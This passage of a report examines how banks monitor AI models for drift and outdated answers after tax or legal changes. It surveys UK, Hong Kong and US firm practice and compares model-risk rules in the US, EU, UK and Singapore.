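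The number of runs matters when a firm compares such figures. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. A firm should therefore use the same number of runs before and after an upgrade. It should also repeat some tests with saved tool responses, as Khatchadourian suggests, so that it doesn't mistake new data for a change in the model.

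If an agent keeps making the same decision, that is weak evidence that the decision is correct. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that the agent may be overlooking the same fact each time.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the firm has already decided what to do. The response should be as narrow as the fault allows.

| Alarm | What to check first | Response until the fault is fixed |
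|---|---|---|
| Old answers on a changed rule | The rule engine and the documents | Stop answering questions on that rule and send them to a person |
| Sharp fall in the weekly score | The search index and the model version | Return to the last tested version, or suspend the service |
| High PSI | New customers or a change in how the firm records data | Limit the service to the kinds of customer it was tested on |
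| Suspected change by the provider | The regression tests | Continue if the tests pass |
| Repeated losses beyond a risk limit | Recent volatility | Reduce positions and use a short-window volatility estimate |

Restricting the model's task keeps the workload manageable for the bank's staff. If 2.5% of 1,000 daily questions concern the changed rules, staff would have to answer 25 a day instead of all 1,000. They would need the new rules to refer to.

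For a tax amount, the simpler fallback could be the rule engine or a fixed page with the current figure. An older version of the model is a poor fallback after a law changes, because its knowledge is probably more outdated. Reverting to it also loses the newer version's improvements. In the test of relevance judgements, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct answers, but moving back lost 21.8%.

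After an upgrade, a firm could send only the riskiest questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases. In the three examples they discuss, the better warning signal caught between 29% and 40% of the new errors, but only one example showed a clear net gain in accuracy. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a set of at most 164 problems, or about three problems. The researchers also chose the signals after seeing the results.

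Khatchadourian and Franco propose sending critical cases to a person when outputs vary too much, and requiring several runs to agree before a high-stakes decision. Their experiments measured consistency, so they don't show how well either procedure works.

The firm also has to correct wrong answers it has already given, so it needs a record of the question, date, model version and documents used for every answer. With the register's date for the new SALT cap, it could find everyone who was told after July 4, 2025 that the cap for that year was $10,000, and notify them before they file or while they can still amend their return.

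## Surveys of firms and supervisors' rules

A bank that keeps a register of rule changes could use it to test whether its AI tax assistant still gives the old cap on the state and local tax (SALT) deduction. Evidence on whether firms run tests like this comes mostly from surveys in which firms describe their own practice. A firm may truthfully report that it monitors its models when it only tracks a weekly accuracy score, which could easily miss a few changed rules.

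### What UK firms report

The latest official survey in the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the FCA. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them completed the full survey. Of the 196, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part in 2024. The two groups differ in make-up as well as size, so the rise may partly reflect which firms answered.

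The 2026 survey has no meaningful response rate. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) encouraged all firms to complete it by July 31, and the FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms. Those with an AI programme were probably more likely to reply.

Many of the percentages are shares of AI systems, not of firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of all systems in the survey, but ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems. If every system at those ten firms were generative, the generative share at the remaining firms would be 23%. The finding that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents is based on the 105 firms that responded in full, so it represents about 84 firms. If none of the other 91 respondents had agents, the share of all respondents would be 43%.

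Most firms had formal governance for AI, but controls on data risks were more common before deployment than afterwards. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. A contract can oblige a supplier to announce model updates, and Lewis Silkin lists such updates among the points firms now negotiate. But the supplier doesn't know whether the bank's search index still contains outdated documents, such as last year's tax guide.

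The FCA has also tested firms' AI systems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. This is better evidence than firms' descriptions of themselves, although The Paypers does not report how many firms had failed to do so.

### Surveys in Hong Kong and worldwide

Two Hong Kong surveys from 2026 gave quite different figures for agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions as well as produce text.

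| Survey | Who answered | Already using agentic AI | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Futures Commission, July–August | 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates | 30% | 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems |
| Hong Kong Academy of Finance, January–July | Financial institutions and technology suppliers | 13% | 90% of institutions used or planned to use generative AI |

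The first survey, described in HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, covered only large groups, which may explain the higher figure. In the second, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, 86% of institutions used or planned to use generative AI for compliance, and keeping up with regulatory changes was one of the main current uses. But a compliance team that learns of a new rule this way still has to tell whoever runs the customer chatbot.

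Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents used workflows built on external foundation models. Most of these firms probably can't use methods that need access to the models' weights.

*Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, which the EU markets regulator ESMA published with the Alan Turing Institute and the Institut Louis Bachelier, gives more detail on individual uses. It draws on an expert workshop, so it can show that some firms used a model for a given task, but not how many did or how well the model performed.

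### Banks' models in the pandemic

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how Covid-19 had affected their machine learning models. The survey is a rare source of evidence on models that were already in use when conditions suddenly changed. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, found that about 35% of the 26 banks in the sample, or about nine, reported a negative effect on model performance.

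The 26 banks held around 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the researchers left them out because there were too few to represent the sector. The think tank Bruegel writes that the survey went to 26 banks, which would mean that all of them replied. Bholat and colleagues describe the survey as voluntary and don't say how many banks received it.

They attribute the worse performance to large changes in economic variables, such as rising unemployment, and to mortgage forbearance, which lets borrowers pause or reduce their payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models. Forbearance is an example of concept drift. A borrower who lost her job might previously have missed three payments, but with a payment holiday she missed none. A model trained on earlier years would have predicted too many defaults among such borrowers.

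The banks rated the effect on a scale from large negative to large positive and did not report error rates or losses. A later summary, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), cautions that the answers don't show how important the affected models were to each bank.

The survey may also have come too early to detect some of the damage. Default figures for loans made that spring were still incomplete in August, so some banks may have reported no harm because they could not see it yet. The Bank of England concluded that firms needed more continuous monitoring and validation. Nobody appears to have run a similar survey on language models after a major change in tax or financial rules.

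### The US guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main guidance on model risk management, which is how a bank validates, approves and monitors its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, issued in 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdraws a handbook booklet and the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

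Under the new guidance, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or redevelop it. The list doesn't include changes in the law, so a bank could treat the 2025 tax act as a change in data relevance, but the wording doesn't require it to.

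The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. This works for a forecast of loan defaults, because it eventually becomes clear which borrowers defaulted. An answer about the SALT cap has no later outcome to compare it with, so somebody has to check it against the law.

The regulators say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

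A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these systems. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. It therefore probably covers neither part of a tax assistant that combines a language model with a rule engine.

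A conventional credit scorecard is in scope. The status of some price models is less clear because the footnote doesn't define generative AI. Chronos, for example, generates possible future values by sampling from the probabilities it predicts, so it could count as a quantitative forecasting model or as a generative one.

### Is the exclusion a gap?

American Banker (2026) argues that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. A validation team that had applied the 2011 guidance to language models can no longer cite it to justify delaying a launch or hiring more testers.

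The other reading is that the regulators have made room for a more suitable approach. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post from an open-source software foundation for finance, describes the exclusion as "not a retreat" and as a chance to influence what comes next. There is a reasonable case for waiting, because the old approach suits models whose design and data a bank can document. That is difficult with a rented model that the provider may replace at 60 days' notice. The previous guidance also stayed in place for 15 years, and detailed rules written for the language models of 2026 would become outdated over such a period.

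How serious the gap is depends on what banks do without guidance and how soon something replaces it. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to manage the risks. The exclusion probably matters less for outdated answers than it seems to, since the guidance is not enforceable and doesn't mention changes in law. It matters more for bought-in models, because the guidance calls for continuing checks that they remain accurate and fit for purpose. Banks buy in many of their language models, and the British survey suggests that firms often rely on suppliers' assurances.

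In April, the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". There appears to be no public record of that request as of the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, published by the FDIC. In it, the agency asks how it should examine banks' technology, focusing mainly on cybersecurity.

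### What examiners have asked since

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the questions were coming up in routine examinations. A later Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), describes questions about the limits on AI agents, the records of their decisions, and how a bank would shut them down. None of the reported questions concerns outdated information.

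On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, following an executive order in October. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing and third-party risk. The OCC suggests stronger controls where an error would have worse consequences, however simple or advanced the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start a payment may need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

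The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the OCC, in its framework, warns of compliance risk when AI gives customers information that is materially inaccurate or inconsistent with product terms. Quoting an overdraft fee that has since changed would fit that description, even though the bank once charged it. After such an error, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and check that it has put things right. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or changes by a supplier can alter its behaviour, though these examples do not include changes in the law.

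The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework is for examiners of the banks the OCC supervises, which National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists as national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. Mayer Brown calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, so state-chartered banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC had no equivalent when it came out.

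### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

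Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 72, the provider must also follow a plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release. Article 26 requires a bank that uses another company's system to monitor it and report certain risks and incidents.

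These duties should help reveal when a credit model becomes less accurate in a recession, but they might not reveal when a new law makes a model's output illegal. Suppose a new law forbids life insurers from considering a cancer that a customer recovered from more than five years ago. A pricing model trained before the law might predict claims as accurately as before, but some of its prices would be illegal. Article 72 covers continued compliance with the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider could follow its monitoring plan and not notice the new insurance law.

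Article 26 of the EU AI Act treats a bank as meeting its monitoring obligation if it complies with the EU's financial rules on internal governance. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance, a bank's compliance function should assess how changes in the law may affect the bank. Someone at the bank would therefore notice a new lending law, but the guidelines contain no instruction to retest each model it affects.

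A chatbot that only answers tax questions is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act mainly requires the chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

### The UK and Singapore

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act for finance and relies on existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model's answers, whereas the US definition refers to quantitative estimates. But the PRA expects banks to monitor much the same changes as the US guidance does, and these do not include new laws.

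Firms seem content with this approach. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at PRA roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. This is evidence of regulated firms' preferences, but it doesn't show how well their models perform.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes customers get. FCA rules also forbid misleading communications. If a bank's chatbot quotes an outdated limit for a tax-free savings account, the effect on the customer is the same whether the figure came from the model's weights or an old page. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on AI agents, updated in October 2026, states that businesses remain responsible for what an agent does even when they use a supplier.

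The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that regulation may eventually need to cover chatbots that give only general information, but that the FCA could not decide this alone.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents as well as older methods. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and apply controls from development through monitoring and change management. The proposal is broader than the US guidance, but a duty to manage changes to an AI system is not the same as a duty to check whether the rules it describes have changed.

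### Would a firm have to notice a changed rule?

Suppose a bank offers customers a chatbot that answers tax questions from stored knowledge, and a tax limit changes after the model's training ends.

| Text | Legal force | Covers this chatbot? | Requires the bank to notice the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | No | No |
| OCC examiner framework | No new requirements | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises | No, but a wrong answer may breach existing law |
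| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | No | No |
| PRA model risk principles | Supervisory expectations | Probably, at the banks they apply to | Not expressly |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Binding | Yes, if the chatbot is part of a regulated retail service | Indirectly, through the duty to monitor outcomes |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Not expressly |

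The texts with the most detail on models focus on system performance, and none explicitly tells firms to check whether the law has changed since the model was trained. The Consumer Duty gives a firm a reason to check, because the firm is responsible for the outcome. But checking outcomes is a slow and incomplete way to find errors caused by outdated law.

Compliance departments already track new laws, but mainly those that bind the bank itself, and the SALT cap applies to the bank's customers. The compliance team would probably learn of a new lending rule within days, but there may be nobody at the bank responsible for noticing that a tax limit quoted by its chatbot has changed.

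Machine-readable rules could make part of this work easier. In August 2026, the FCA launched a service that lets firms' software read its Handbook directly. A bank could connect the service to its register, so that an amended FCA rule triggers the relevant test questions. Capital gains tax rates are not in the Handbook, so the bank would need a separate source for changes in tax law.
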